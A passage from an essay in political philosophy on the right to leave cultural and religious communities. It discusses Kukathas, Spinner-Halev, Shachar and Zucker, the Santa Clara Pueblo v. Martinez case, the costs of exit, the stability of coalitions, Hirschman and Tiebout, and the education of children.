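Kukathas (2013) defends what he calls the principle of simple exit in *Exit, freedom and gender*. Martínez Vera (2013) describes his reasoning in a Chilean law thesis, *Claves para superar las deficiencias del principio de salida simple*. When a group's rules harm some of its members, the stronger members can impose their will, or the weaker ones can try to persuade them. Kukathas thinks both are inadequate, which leaves exit. His principle requires only that nobody recognise a group's power to make people stay or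 obey.

His reply to Okin's point about ability is that the worse a woman's situation is, the stronger her incentive to leave, and he thinks the capacity to leave comes from the incentive. The great migrations away from persecution give his view some support. But a woman who can't read doesn't learn to read by becoming more desperate, and a rule such as a ban on women earning money can make her life worse while also making it harder for her to leave.

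Kukathas has better arguments about state intervention, which he would accept only as a last resort because it may make things worse. Women often defend the practices that outsiders want to abolish, and he thinks change has to come from inside the group. Martínez Vera replies that these women have often learned from childhood to defend the practices, and that Kukathas leaves the victims to end their own oppression.

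Indoctrination can explain some women's support for a community's rules, but if outsiders assume it whenever they dislike a rule, nothing a woman says can count in the rule's favour. It would be fairer to ask whether she has met people who live differently, and whether she could have spoken against the rule without being punished.

Kukathas also requires society to leave room for people who have left their group. He admits that his principle won't satisfy everyone, but doubts that any other proposal would.

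Kukathas takes the epigraph for his chapter from a letter that Raden Adjeng Kartini, a young Javanese noblewoman, wrote in 1899. She thought day and night about escaping her country's strict customs. She felt she could have broken with tradition, but "the love I have for those who gave me life" held her back. No exit payment could have compensated her for leaving them. Love will always keep some people in communities that treat them badly, so it matters how communities treat the people who stay.

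### Reform by an oppressor

Spinner-Halev has a different reason for keeping the state out. He thinks Okin and other feminist critics forget to ask who would enforce women's rights. A state that has oppressed a group for generations can't fairly start rewriting the group's rules for its members' own good. He counts a group as oppressed if its members suffer violations of basic freedoms, severely reduced economic opportunities, or considerable discrimination because they belong to it.

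He also expects such reforms to backfire, because people often cling more tightly to an identity when an oppressor attacks it. His main example is Shah Bano, an Indian Muslim woman who sued her husband for financial support. Her husband then divorced her after 44 years of marriage and argued that Muslim law obliged him to support her for only three months. The Indian Supreme Court ruled that he had to support her until she remarried, and added its own interpretation of the Koran.

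Muslims made up about 11% of India's mostly Hindu population, and many saw the ruling as an attempt to absorb them into Hindu culture. They held large demonstrations all over India, and Parliament passed a law to reverse the ruling. Some Muslim women's organisations and a few Muslim politicians had supported Shah Bano, but the politicians soon lost power.

In Egypt, by contrast, a mostly Muslim legislature gave women the right to leave a marriage and required men to support their former wives, and there was little protest. Spinner-Halev concludes that people will accept a change from their own representatives that they would resist from an alien power. The comparison gives this some support, but the two countries differ in many other ways, and some Muslim clergy also agreed to the Egyptian reform.

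But he would let outsiders step in when a group violates basic rights to physical security and subsistence, as long as they don't cause more harm than they prevent. This would rule out some of the cruelty that Kukathas would tolerate. He also wouldn't extend the argument to groups that the state doesn't oppress, such as Israel's Jewish majority, whose rabbinical courts control marriage and divorce. He would like people there to have the option of civil marriage.

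For oppressed groups with their own family law, Spinner-Halev wants the whole community to choose who interprets that law, instead of leaving interpretation to male clergy or state judges. He also wants the state to educate girls, help women find work, and make sure that divorced women have enough to live on. He says, correctly, that his proposal doesn't change the group's laws, but it does change who makes them. Under a similar requirement, several of Alexander's islands would lose their absolute monarchs.

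Elections may not help the women much either. Zucker objects that whatever stops women from leaving a group can also stop them from speaking up inside it. She cites Gurpreet Mahajan's account of how liberal men made the family law of India's Parsi community fairer to women without any women taking part. That improvement depended on the men being liberal.

If a new guarantor divides resources, Spinner-Halev's argument will apply to fewer communities. The argument depends on a history of oppression, and the new guarantor may not have oppressed anyone, although communities will certainly ask who built it and whose values it learned. A group that has just received its fair share and protection from invasion would also find it harder to claim that it is still oppressed. The argument would remain strongest for peoples with recent reasons to distrust whoever controls the guarantor.

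### Splitting authority

The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar wants to spare people the choice between submitting to their group and leaving it. In *Transformative accommodation* (2009), she proposes that the group and the state share authority over the same people and compete for their loyalty. Under the scheme in her book *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the two each control parts of every area of law, so neither controls a whole area. If one authority doesn't give people a proper remedy, they may turn to the other at points fixed in advance.

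Family law decides both who belongs to a group and how members divide their property. In the religious district, a religious court could decide who is married, while the guarantor's court would have the final word on how a couple divides its property. A woman whose religious judges awarded her nothing could take the dispute to the guarantor's court without giving up her faith. The religious judges might then award fairer settlements to keep people from going elsewhere.

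Shachar's scheme would work better if people could wait until a dispute arises to choose which law governs it. After the Shah Bano case, India let Muslim couples choose secular law for their disputes, but only when they married. Spinner-Halev says few couples chose it. A bride who raises the subject may seem to distrust her husband before the marriage has begun, and a wife who later discovers that she needs secular law can't use it.

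Spinner-Halev thinks that splitting authority over family law between the state and a religious community can also make things worse for women. If Jewish law in Israel gives men more control over whether a divorce happens, and the state makes divorce more expensive for men, some men may refuse to grant one. The wife would then have a better claim to property but couldn't collect it without the divorce. The rules on divorce and property affect each other too much for a court to fix one and ignore the other.

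Mitnick (2003), in *Individual Vulnerability and Cultural Transformation*, admires the originality of Shachar's scheme but expects it to do little for most of the people at greatest risk. This seems likely if they have to go to the outside court themselves, because women with the most controlling husbands are probably less likely to know about it or dare to use it. The court might reach more women if it reviewed every settlement automatically, but then its involvement would no longer depend on members' choices.

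### The state's share of the blame

Zucker argues that the state has often helped to make women vulnerable, and that supporters of intervention and supporters of exit both overlook this when they treat the state as a bystander deciding whether to step in. For example, if a welfare office discriminates against women from a minority, they depend more on their husbands and on community leaders. Zucker thinks the state should begin by removing obstacles like this one.

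She doubts that many women benefit when the state imprisons their relatives. The women may lose the family's income and their place in the community at once. Telling them only that they may leave puts the whole burden on them, and in some places no wider society would accept them. So she proposes what she calls gradational exit, in which a person withdraws from one practice or part of community life without leaving the rest. For example, a woman in a polygamous marriage might want to move out but stay in her village and keep practising her religion. She may need legal aid and a small income more than help moving to the capital.

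Zucker's argument applies with some force to a division of resources. A guarantor that gives 1,000 units to the tenth community and lets 900 members control them has made the other 100 dependent on their neighbours. It can't then treat their poverty as the community's private affair. The guarantor might at least give each member title to a home, so that they don't lose it in a dispute with the majority.

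Partial exit works less well for rules that need nearly everyone to follow them. A woman can leave a marriage without ending anyone else's, but if the shopkeeper opens on Saturday, the day becomes a little less quiet for everyone. The district could probably tolerate one open shop on the edge of town. If all 100 dissenters opened shops, the other 900 would lose the main thing they came for.

### Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez

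In 1941 Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico, married a Navajo man. *Tribal sovereignty and the Santa Clara Pueblo case* (Song, 2009) describes how they and their eight children lived on the reservation, practised the Pueblo's religion and spoke its traditional language, Tewa. But an ordinance the Pueblo had adopted in 1939 gave membership to the children of male members who married outsiders and denied it to the children of female members who did.

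The children could not vote in tribal elections or hold secular office. They could not inherit their mother's home or her rights in the communal land, and would have no right to stay on the reservation after she died. The rule dated only from a 1939 ordinance. The constitution Santa Clara Pueblo adopted in 1935 had let the council admit the children of any mixed marriage, whether the mother or the father was the member. The ordinance also stopped the Pueblo from naturalising anyone, so Martinez's husband could not solve the problem by becoming a member.

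Martinez tried to persuade the Pueblo to change the rule. When that failed, she and her daughter Audrey sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which forbids tribal governments to deny anyone the equal protection of their laws. The trial judge ruled for the Pueblo, reasoning that its people understood their own values best and had to live with the decision. The Court of Appeals disagreed. It found that the Pueblo's interest in the rule wasn't strong enough to justify the discrimination, because the rule was recent and excluded children who were culturally Santa Claran.

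In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision without ruling on whether the ordinance was fair. The majority held that the tribe was immune from such suits and that the Act gave federal courts only the power to review detentions. Martinez would have to rely on the Pueblo's own institutions unless Congress changed the law. Justice Byron White dissented, pointing out that the Pueblo's council held both legislative and judicial power, so she would have to take her complaint to the authorities she was accusing.

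The case is awkward for everyone who relies on a right of exit to protect people from oppression by their community. Julia Martinez could leave, but she wanted to stay. Audrey wanted to be admitted and had no membership to give up. The family needed protection from the community's power to decide who belonged, as did the women of the Italian Alps who lost their rights by marrying men from other villages.

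Spinner-Halev and Shachar both discuss the case. The other verdicts below apply each writer's general argument to it.

| Writer | Should a federal court overturn the rule? | What the family would get |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The family has a just claim, but who may enforce it is a separate question | Equal membership, if a suitable authority can order it |
| Kukathas | No | Freedom to leave |
| Okin | Probably yes | Membership on the same terms as the children of male members |
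| Spinner-Halev | No, given how the United States has treated Native Americans | Freedom to leave, and a chance of reform from inside |
| Shachar | No, but the court should have offered another remedy | Support such as educational loans, without membership |
| Zucker | Probably not as a first step | Public services and legal help that don't depend on membership |

Spinner-Halev criticises Shachar's solution because Audrey would have more money but would still be an outsider in the place where she grew up. That's fair, although his own solution gives her even less. He makes a good point that leaving a tribe requires no visa or escape route, and that many Native Americans have done it. But a person who leaves may still lose an entire way of life.

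The Pueblo eventually changed the rule itself. *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012) reported that members had voted overwhelmingly for a change. According to *Title 4 Tribal Membership Chapters 25 26* (2025), the Pueblo repealed the 1939 ordinance in December 2014. Its membership law now has sections on people with only one member parent, and the headings don't distinguish between mothers and fathers. In its *Tribal Enrollment Code* (2026), the Pueblo likewise asks such applicants about "the parent who is a member".

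This supports those who wanted to leave reform to the community, but it also shows how long reform can take. The repeal came 36 years after the Supreme Court's decision and 75 years after the ordinance, so a child born to such a marriage in 1940 would have been 74. Nobody knows whether a court order in 1978 would have brought the change sooner or made the Pueblo defend the rule for longer.

### Judging a community

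Someone who has to judge a contested rule could ask four questions about it. The Pueblo's 1939 ordinance shows how they work.

1. **Who makes the rule?** Look for the people who can change it, whatever the charter says about the whole community. At Santa Clara this was the council.
2. **Who bears it?** A rule deserves more suspicion when the people who make it don't have to live with it. A male member could marry whomever he liked and his children would still belong, so the ordinance cost him nothing.
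3. **Who can contest it?** Members need somewhere to complain that the rule-makers don't control, and they must be able to complain without losing their homes or jobs. Martinez could appeal only to the council, and her children couldn't even vote for it.
4. **Who has left?** At the time of the case, about 1,200 members lived on the reservation and 150 elsewhere, so 11% of members were away. This doesn't reveal much, since people also move for work or marriage. It would be more telling if women left far more often than men, or if the leavers all gave the same reason. A community that nobody has left may be a very good one, or one that people can't get out of, and the answers to the other questions help to tell which.

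If a community threatens people's physical safety or leaves them without enough to live on, the guarantor should act before it has gone through all the questions. For other rules, I would start with the third question. An independent hearing is a much smaller intrusion than a new law, and it helps people like Audrey Martinez, who never wanted to leave. If the rule-makers have also exempted themselves, the hearing should have the power to suspend the rule for the person who complains. The community can then keep the rule for everyone who accepts it, unless a few exceptions would destroy it, as they would the quiet Saturday. In that case the judge has to choose between the 900 and the 100, and the best remedy may be to pay the dissenters for what they lose under the rule.

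## Writing a right of exit that people can use

The Peace of Augsburg, a treaty of 1555, let each prince in the Holy Roman Empire choose the religion of his territory and let subjects who could not accept it emigrate. But those subjects first had to pay off their debts to the prince, which some could never do. The political philosopher Brian Barry uses this history against defenders of group autonomy, complaining that these defenders praise the right of exit but tend not to insist that people can exercise it. His argument appears in an extract from *Culture and Equality* (2001) that Matravers and Pike reprinted in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy* (2003).

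No rule can remove every cost of leaving. In *The Right to Exit Religion*, a study of Hasidic Jews in New York, Rothschild (2025) argues that the right should protect people from prohibitive costs, but admits that this standard is relative. A guarantor that has to apply it to many different communities needs a more definite standard that an inspector could check.

### Five things an inspector could check

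To use a right of exit, people need freedom from force and threats, knowledge of the alternatives, the skills to live outside the community, the material means to leave, and a place that will take them.

Force can be hard to detect. A community with no guards can still hold a man by threatening to publish what he once confessed, or by hinting that his sister will suffer if he goes. People who leave under such threats tend to take almost nothing and go at night or while they are already outside for another reason, such as a hospital visit. An inspector should therefore look at how people left as well as how many. Every adult could also be required to spend an hour a year alone with an outsider, away from home, so that nobody attracts suspicion by going.

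Members can be unaware of their options for leaving even when nobody has broken a rule. Hope and Ludlow argue that no community may keep its members ignorant of the rest of the world, but they let it describe that world as depraved, since no neutral authority could say what a balanced picture would be. They point out that groups such as the Quakers and the Mennonites survive while surrounded by people who live very differently. To check whether members know their options, an inspector could ask 100 randomly chosen members where they could go and what they could take. If the charter promises half a unit and 70 of them believe they would get nothing, the promise isn't working.

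To leave, people need skills such as the outside language, basic literacy and some idea of how to rent a room. Rothschild argues that New York has let many pupils at Hasidic schools, especially boys, go without a basic secular education, and that this makes it extremely difficult for them to leave as adults. An inspector could check how leavers are doing after a few years, and whether many have gone back because they couldn't cope. Former kibbutz members, who earned more than similar people in the city, would pass this check easily. The inspector would also have to test some of those who stayed, because people with the fewest skills may never leave.

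The material means of leaving include identity papers, a place to sleep for the first week, an exit payment that arrives in time, and perhaps a lawyer for people with children. If nearly everyone who leaves has a relative outside, that is a bad sign, because people without one probably stayed for lack of a place to sleep.

A person can leave a community and still lack a destination for many years. The philosopher Hannah Arendt, whose case Hope and Ludlow describe, fled Germany after the Gestapo arrested her in 1933, and did not have citizenship again until she became an American in 1951. To check this condition, an inspector could measure the time between a person's departure and the day another community accepts them as a full member.

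A member needs all five conditions at once to be able to leave. If each holds for 80% of members and the failures are independent, only about 33% of members have a usable right of exit. The failures probably cluster, since a member with no schooling is also more likely to have no money, so the figure would be between 33% and 80%. A community could score well on each condition even though most of its members couldn't leave.

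### Which costs a community may impose

Researchers have studied who leaves religions, and why, much more than the costs of leaving. *Religious Exit Costs* (2025) reports little systematic theorising about the forms these costs take. Barry's book usefully divides them into intrinsic, associative and external costs.

Intrinsic costs are part of ceasing to be a member. An excommunicated Catholic loses the sacraments, and no government could restore them. Associative costs arise when other people use their own freedom, as when a leaver's old friends stop inviting him to dinner. A state could perhaps order them to invite him, but it shouldn't. External costs are losses the group has no right to inflict. For example, an employer who belongs to the church might fire a worker for leaving it.

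Barry thinks a community may let people who leave bear intrinsic and associative costs, but not external ones. He says a church may punish disobedience only by expulsion, and that nobody who leaves or is expelled should suffer "gratuitous losses". He applies the same idea to Jewish and Muslim divorce law, which treats men and women unequally. He thinks a liberal state should leave this law alone as long as people follow it only because they want to remain members in good standing, but has a reason to act if a woman follows it because she would otherwise lose her home.

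Philosophers disagree about whether intrinsic costs make people less free to leave. Barry treats an opportunity as an objective fact. In his example, a crew has the opportunity to sail when wind and tide are right, even if they stay in port because of a bad omen. He is criticising Bhikhu Parekh, who thinks people have an opportunity only if their culture disposes them to take it. If a woman believes that leaving her church means damnation, she has the opportunity to leave on Barry's view but not on Parekh's.

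Barry's view is more practical for a guarantor. Inspectors can't measure a cultural disposition, and a guarantor that tried to remove the fear of damnation would be trying to change people's religion. But his view is fair only if people can find out what others believe. The crew's decision to stay in port looks much less free if the captain invented the omen and forbade them to talk to other sailors.

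Real cases often combine all three kinds of cost. Robert Bear, a Pennsylvania farmer, sued the Reformed Mennonite Church after it excommunicated him and told its members to shun him. He said his wife and children no longer spoke to him, and that he couldn't hire workers, borrow money or sell his produce. In 1975 the state's supreme court allowed the suit to go ahead. In Barry's scheme, losing communion was an intrinsic cost, his family's silence was an associative one, and the damage to the farm seems to be an external one.

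The last of these is hard to classify, because each neighbour who refused to buy from Bear was also choosing whom to deal with, as a friend does when he stops inviting someone to dinner. But together, such refusals can cut a leaver off from necessities. If a baker in a city won't serve him, he can go to another, but in a remote colony where members own every shop, he may go hungry. A charter could let members refuse him private company while requiring them to go on selling him food, medicine and transport.

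Shunning by relatives is probably the associative cost that keeps the most people from leaving. Barry's principles seem to let a church expel a mother for speaking to her son after he has left. That threat also gives the son a reason to stay, because he knows that if he leaves, she will have to choose between him and her church. A guarantor could forbid communities to punish anyone for keeping in touch with close relatives. This would interfere a little with church discipline, but members who sincerely wanted to shun their relatives could still do so.

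Outsiders can also make it harder to leave. Rothschild found that when Hasidic parents divorce and only one leaves the community, New York courts sometimes give custody to the parent who stays, keep the children in Hasidic schools, and tell the other parent to follow the schools' religious rules at home. A parent who has left may therefore still have to live by those rules when the children visit. If a society tolerates strict communities because their members can leave, its courts weaken that justification by making it harder to leave. A guarantor of the right of exit would have to review its own decisions as well as the communities'.

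### What staying does not prove

Members who stay in a community haven't necessarily accepted everything that happens to them there, even if the community passes every check and imposes only permissible costs. In Plato's *Crito*, the Laws of Athens do treat staying as agreement, telling Socrates that he agreed to obey because he could have taken his property and left. Green cites that passage in *Rights of Exit*, which opens with the modern version of the argument, that people who complain about a group's rules should "love it or leave it".

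Hardly anyone accepts this argument from a state. A government that bans opposition newspapers can't defend the ban by saying that its citizens are free to leave. Green thinks that many groups are as hard to leave as a state and that some are impossible to leave. He cites Jean-Paul Sartre's view that a Jew is someone whom other people consider a Jew. A man may give up his community's religion and customs, but his neighbours, and perhaps the police, may still treat him as a member.

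Chandran Kukathas argued that people may freely take serious risks. Green agreed, but said that this missed the point. If the risks of leaving a state are reason enough to give citizens rights besides exit, members of a group can do without those rights only if leaving the group is much less risky. For some members it isn't. An engineer who moves from Canada to Australia may lose less than a farmer's wife who leaves her church and stays in the same county.

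Simple arithmetic supports Green's conclusion. Suppose that life in the community is worth 10 to a member when it treats her well, life outside is worth 8, and the losses from the move itself come to 5. Leaving would give her only 3, so she will stay until mistreatment has taken away more than 7. If the losses from moving fall to 1, she will put up with mistreatment that takes away up to 3. Even if they fall to zero, she will put up with up to 2, because life in the community is that much better for her than life outside. Making exit easier therefore limits how badly a majority can treat her, but the members who get the most out of a community remain the easiest to exploit.

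In his 1992 article on cultural rights, Kukathas would hold groups to the liberal ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment even when their members are free to leave. Green replies that nothing in Kukathas's argument supports this exception. If members' freedom to leave gives a community its authority, it's hard to see why that authority shouldn't extend to cruelty. If it doesn't, members must have some rights that don't depend on their freedom to leave.

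Green also cites *Thomas v. Norris*, a 1992 Canadian case. Several men had seized David Thomas, a Coast Salish man, and held him for days to initiate him as a spirit dancer against his will. They claimed a collective right to carry on the tradition, but a court in British Columbia ordered them to pay him damages. Thomas could have moved away afterwards, but that would not have addressed his complaint about what the men had done to him.

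### Exit depends on entry

The right of exit depends partly on the society the leaver wants to enter, as the editors note in *On Exit* (2013), the collection that includes Kukathas's later defence of simple exit. A strict community may have good reasons to turn people away. Restrictions on dress and diet, like the sacrifices that nineteenth-century communes required, can screen out people who wouldn't contribute, as Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues explain in a blog post for Oxford University Press. But these restrictions also leave other communities' dissenters with fewer places to go.

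Hope and Ludlow add that outsiders could join a small community in large numbers to undermine it. They tentatively suggest letting cultural communities choose their members and requiring economic ones to admit everybody, so a person could belong to one of each. They doubt that anyone would need to enforce the requirement, since they can't imagine economic communities flourishing by shutting people out. That seems optimistic. A rich community could do well by excluding people who would cost it money, and a community organised around European culture would, as Hope and Ludlow admit, also be organised around wealth and power.

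Having many communities helps a leaver less than one might expect, because communities often turn away the same people for the same reasons. If each of nine other communities had a 20% chance of accepting her, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would accept her would be about 87%. But all nine may well refuse someone who is old and ill, or who has a reputation for making trouble.

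So the scheme needs at least one destination that can't refuse anybody, like the capital in the Archipelago. For people no other community will accept, the right of exit is only as good as life in that place. If it resembles a refugee camp, many of them will reasonably stay where they are, and their communities will know this. The guarantor should judge the destination by how people live there after five years, since almost anywhere can provide shelter at first.

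Sometimes the place people want to enter doesn't exist. Hope and Ludlow imagine young Lakota who have built their lives around an online Lakota community but find its policies unethical and keep getting outvoted. They could start a second Lakota community if they had the technical skills and enough followers. Without these, being welcomed in the capital wouldn't replace what they lose, because they want to live as Lakota under different policies.

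People who are expelled need a destination more urgently than people who choose to leave, since they haven't had time to look for one. Hope and Ludlow conclude that if communities may expel people, everyone must have somewhere plausible to go without delay. They don't settle who should provide the resources for a new start. A simple rule would delay any expulsion until the person has a home elsewhere. In the meantime, the community could keep a dangerous member away from others, but it couldn't leave him at the border.

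### Whose consent a move needs

Mathematical economists have studied which arrangements last when people can move between groups. Murat Sertel classified membership rules by whether entry and exit are free or require the group's approval. In *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (2002), Anna Bogomolnaia and Matthew Jackson assume that each person cares only about who is in their group. An arrangement is stable if nobody wants to make a move that the rules allow. When a move requires a group's approval, the group approves if the move leaves none of its members worse off.

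In the simplest difficult case, Ann wants Ben's company and Ben wants to live alone. They can live either together or apart, and the rules determine which arrangement can last.

| What a move requires | Ann and Ben together | Ann and Ben apart |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mover's wish | Unstable, because Ben leaves | Unstable, because Ann moves in with him |
| Also the new group's consent | Unstable, because Ben leaves | Stable, because Ben turns Ann away |
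| Also the old group's consent | Stable, because Ann won't let Ben go | Stable, because Ben turns Ann away |

Suppose Ann wants to live with Ben, but Ben wants to live apart from her. If people can move into a house without the residents' consent, Ann will follow Ben from house to house forever. Letting Ben refuse her entry allows them to settle in separate houses.

With three people, control over who joins may not be enough to make a living arrangement last. Suppose Ann most wants to live with Ben, Ben with Cara, and Cara with Ann. Each would rather live with their second choice than alone, but would rather live alone than in a group of three. If Ann and Ben share a house, Ben leaves to join Cara, who accepts him. Cara then leaves him for Ann, and Ann soon leaves Cara for Ben. They are back where they started, and no arrangement lasts even though every newcomer was welcome.

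If the old group must also consent, a stable arrangement always exists. Every move makes the mover better off. It doesn't hurt the people she joins or leaves, because both groups have consented, and it doesn't affect anyone else. So if we score each person by how highly they rank their current group among the possible groups, each move raises the total score. A fixed number of people can form groups in only a finite number of ways, so the total can't keep rising, and eventually nobody has a permitted move left.

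But the guarantee of stability depends on letting members veto each other's departures. In the two-person case, the group counts as stable even though Ben wants to leave and Ann won't let him. A guarantor that insists on free exit therefore can't also promise that membership will settle down whatever people want. Some instability seems acceptable, since the alternative is to let Ann keep Ben.

The instability may also be milder in practice than in these examples. Bogomolnaia and Jackson show that a stable arrangement exists even under free movement if every pair of people value each other's company equally and each person adds up the value of their companions. A mover's gain then equals the increase in the total value of all the companionships, so every move raises the total, and the moves must eventually end. Ann and Ben don't settle because her attachment is one-sided.

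Ordinary moving costs also help, since people won't move every month for a small improvement. A charter could add a notice period of, say, three months for someone the community can't quickly replace, such as its only doctor. That would give the others time to adjust without letting them stop the person from leaving. The notice period shouldn't apply to anyone leaving because of violence.

### Signing the right away

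Some people want to give up the right to leave, such as a nun who takes vows for life. Communities may also want members to give it up. One that has built a sea wall, for example, may want its engineers to commit to staying for thirty years. It would be paternalistic for a guarantor to ignore all such promises.

English and American courts may order someone who breaks an employment contract to pay damages, but they won't order him to keep working. A church may teach that a nun's vow still binds her before God, but the police won't bring her back to the convent. Charters could follow the same principle, so that a person who breaks a long commitment might owe money but would still be free to leave.

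The damages would need a limit. An engineer who leaves after ten years might owe the cost of finding and training a replacement. If he owed his part of the sea wall's value, he would be in much the same position as subjects under the Peace of Augsburg who couldn't pay their prince.

Some agreements continue to bind people after they have left. In *Bixler v. Superior Court* (2022), which Rothschild discusses, former Scientologists sued the Church of Scientology for harassment they said began after they reported alleged rapes to the police. They had irrevocably agreed to take any dispute with the Church to its own tribunals. A California appeals court refused to enforce the agreement because it would have bound them for ever to a faith they had a constitutional right to leave. Two law professors objected that no court had previously let people break contracts to make leaving a faith easier.

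Their worry is reasonable, since others who leave might use the ruling to escape ordinary debts. But this agreement had no end date, covered every kind of dispute, and put former members before judges who belonged to the faith they had rejected. A promise to let a church tribunal settle a dispute over last year's rent would be much easier to defend.

Hope and Ludlow ask which rights people may give up. They think a Puritan community may renounce carnal pleasures and even music, which Geneva restricted during the Reformation. But they wonder how people who have never heard music could understand what they are renouncing. They conclude that nobody may give up the things needed to reconsider the decision, including basic education and knowledge of life elsewhere.

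They test this on someone who volunteers to be a slave. He would have to remain free to learn about other communities and visit them, at least virtually, and might have to set aside a deposit large enough to start again. They recognise that a slave with a deposit and a right to leave isn't fully a slave. They find it harder to decide about someone who takes a pill that makes him permanently resistant to learning about other ways of life, because he chose it freely but his later self could never question the choice.

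They conclude that people should always have the means to undo past choices, even when this conflicts with a community's integrity. That is too strict for some short commitments. Suppose a group of recovering addicts moves to an island and asks the staff to keep the boats locked for 90 days. A member who demands a boat on the fourth day may be exactly the person the rule was meant to help, and he may later be grateful that the staff refused.

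A guarantor could permit commitments like this if adults make them for a short, fixed time and an outside doctor can end them early. Each renewal should happen away from the island, after the person has spent some time free to leave. A forty-year commitment is different because someone aged 20 would be deciding for the person they will be at 60, who may have different beliefs and a family they couldn't have imagined at 20.

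### Whether exit disciplines communities

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman argues that departing members can alert an organisation's leaders that something is wrong, giving them a chance to correct it before the organisation collapses. This works only if the leaders notice the loss and care about it. It also helps if some members are slow to leave, because an organisation that loses everybody at once has no time to improve.

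Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) presents the classic model of choosing between communities by moving. In it, people choose a town for its taxes and services much as shoppers choose goods. Tiebout explicitly assumes that people can move freely, know what every town offers, and have many towns to choose from. He also assumes that everyone lives on dividends, so nobody needs to live near a job. Finally, he assumes that one town's actions have no side effects on another, and that each town has an ideal size, which it tries to reach by attracting people or keeping them out.

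A society in which people live mainly on their shares would meet the assumption about dividends much better than America did in 1956. Capable AI could also help people compare thousands of charters. But the assumption that people can move freely is harder to meet for a religious community than for a suburb. The blog essay *When the Market Eats Itself* criticizes people who apply market models to religion for using their conclusion without their conditions. Leaving a demanding religion can mean losing one's family and entire social network, which is usually much worse than a new mortgage and a longer commute. A congregation can therefore deteriorate much further than a town can before its members leave.

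Even if all the assumptions of Tiebout's model hold, moving mostly sorts people into communities they prefer rather than improving those communities. A town that bans Saturday trading and a town that permits it can both survive if each has enough residents who like its rule. This is good for people who can move, but it gives neither majority much reason to treat its dissenters better.

Ilya Somin is more hopeful about what he calls foot voting. In *Free to Move* (2020), he argues that people have a better reason to inform themselves when they move than when they vote in an election. One vote in an American presidential election has perhaps a one in 60 million chance of deciding the result, so most voters have little reason to study the issues. Someone choosing where to live will certainly feel the consequences of that choice, and so tends to study the options more carefully.

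Black Americans who left the South in the early twentieth century are one of his main examples. Many had very little schooling, yet they found out where conditions were better and went there. Stewart Tolnay and E. M. Beck (1992), in *Racial Violence and Black Migration in the American South, 1910 to 1930*, found that more Black people left counties where lynchings were more frequent. They also argue that losing so many workers gave white elites a reason to restrain the violence. If so, exit helped some people who stayed, but only because so many workers left an economy that badly needed them.

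Most moves have less dramatic causes. When the US Census Bureau asks Americans why they moved, they mostly mention housing, family or work, which fits Scott Alexander's doubt that many people choose a home for its politics. Somin replies that government policies affect rents and jobs, so people who move for cheaper rent or better work are responding to policy without knowing it. That is true of zoning and taxes, but when someone leaves for a cheaper flat, the community learns nothing about how it treats dissenters.

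Communities sometimes change when membership becomes less attractive. Montero, Yang and Yentzen (2025), in *The Price of Faith*, studied a church in sub-Saharan Africa using its administrative records and member surveys. When belonging meant giving up more economic opportunities, membership grew more slowly and existing members became less satisfied. The church then founded schools and health institutions and put less emphasis on its "healthy living" rules. This is fairly good evidence that religious leaders respond to pressure on membership. But slower growth can reflect fewer recruits as well as more departures, and the church relaxed rules that burdened members in general. A rule that hurts only a small minority may never affect membership enough for anyone to notice.

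Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave. If a state school gets worse, the parents most likely to complain may move their children to private schools, and the head teacher then hears fewer complaints. In a community, departures can also change the result of a vote. Suppose 450 of 1,000 members oppose a rule and need to persuade 51 more to win a majority. If the 100 strongest opponents leave, the other 350 must persuade 101 people to win a majority of the remaining 900, and must do so without their best campaigners.

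Rulers can exploit this by getting rid of their critics. In 1976 East Germany took away the citizenship of Wolf Biermann, a dissident singer, while he was touring the West. For many years it also allowed some troublesome citizens to emigrate while keeping most people in.

In 1989, though, departures seem to have helped start the protests that brought down the East German government. Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim (2003), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics in Collective Action*, compared emigration and protest in different parts of the country. Protest increased with emigration up to a point, then decreased at higher levels of emigration. They argue that the first departures showed people how widespread the discontent was, while heavier losses broke up the networks people needed to organise.

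A guarantor could try to preserve the useful part of this effect. It could publish how many people leave each community and, if they agree, their reasons. It could also let leavers visit and speak to anyone who wants to listen, so that a community doesn't lose its critics completely when they move. But it shouldn't ask anyone to stay for the sake of reform. Even if the shopkeeper is the best campaigner against the Saturday rule, he is entitled to stop campaigning and open a shop somewhere else.

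## Children and others who never chose their community

The shopkeeper can at least weigh what he would give up by leaving the religious district against what he hopes to find elsewhere, but his eight-year-old daughter can't. She never agreed to the charter, she has nothing to compare the district with, and she learned what a good life is from the people she might one day need to leave. Defenders of exit can say that an adult who stays has acquiesced, but they can't say this of a child who could leave only by running away.

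### The class on every island

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, Scott Alexander calls children UniGov's most important task. He gives the example of conservative Christians who establish an island community to get away from a godless world, and a daughter born there who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can ask for a free ticket out like anyone else, but Alexander sees that this isn't enough, because an abused child may not know she can leave, may think she is the wicked one, or may feel that leaving would betray her family.

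UniGov also enforces strict laws on child-rearing, which Alexander doesn't spell out. It sends a representative to teach a class that every child must take. The children learn about the other communities, get a basic "non-brainwashed" view of the world, and find out where to go if they want to leave. The list of communities always starts with the capital and ends with the option of founding a new one. Alexander admits this solution isn't perfect.

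Neufeld (2019) proposes something similar for real schools in *Non-Domination and Political Liberal Citizenship Education*. He wants all students to learn that they have an enforceable right to leave any association, including a religious community, and how to use that right.

Some of this is easy to teach neutrally, such as the address of the nearest office and what a leaver may take along. A view of the world is much harder. Suppose the district believes that the Earth is 6,000 years old. A teacher who gives the scientific figure of about 4.5 billion years contradicts the children's parents, and one who avoids the subject leaves the children ignorant of something nearly everyone outside knows. Even a list of communities can favour some of them, as UniGov's does by putting its own capital first.

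Hope and Ludlow doubted that any neutral authority could define a balanced picture. A designer could partly avoid the problem by using several biased accounts. Each community could describe itself, an inspector could remove false statements, and the children could question one person who had moved there and one who had left. This would also give UniGov's teachers less power over what children believe.

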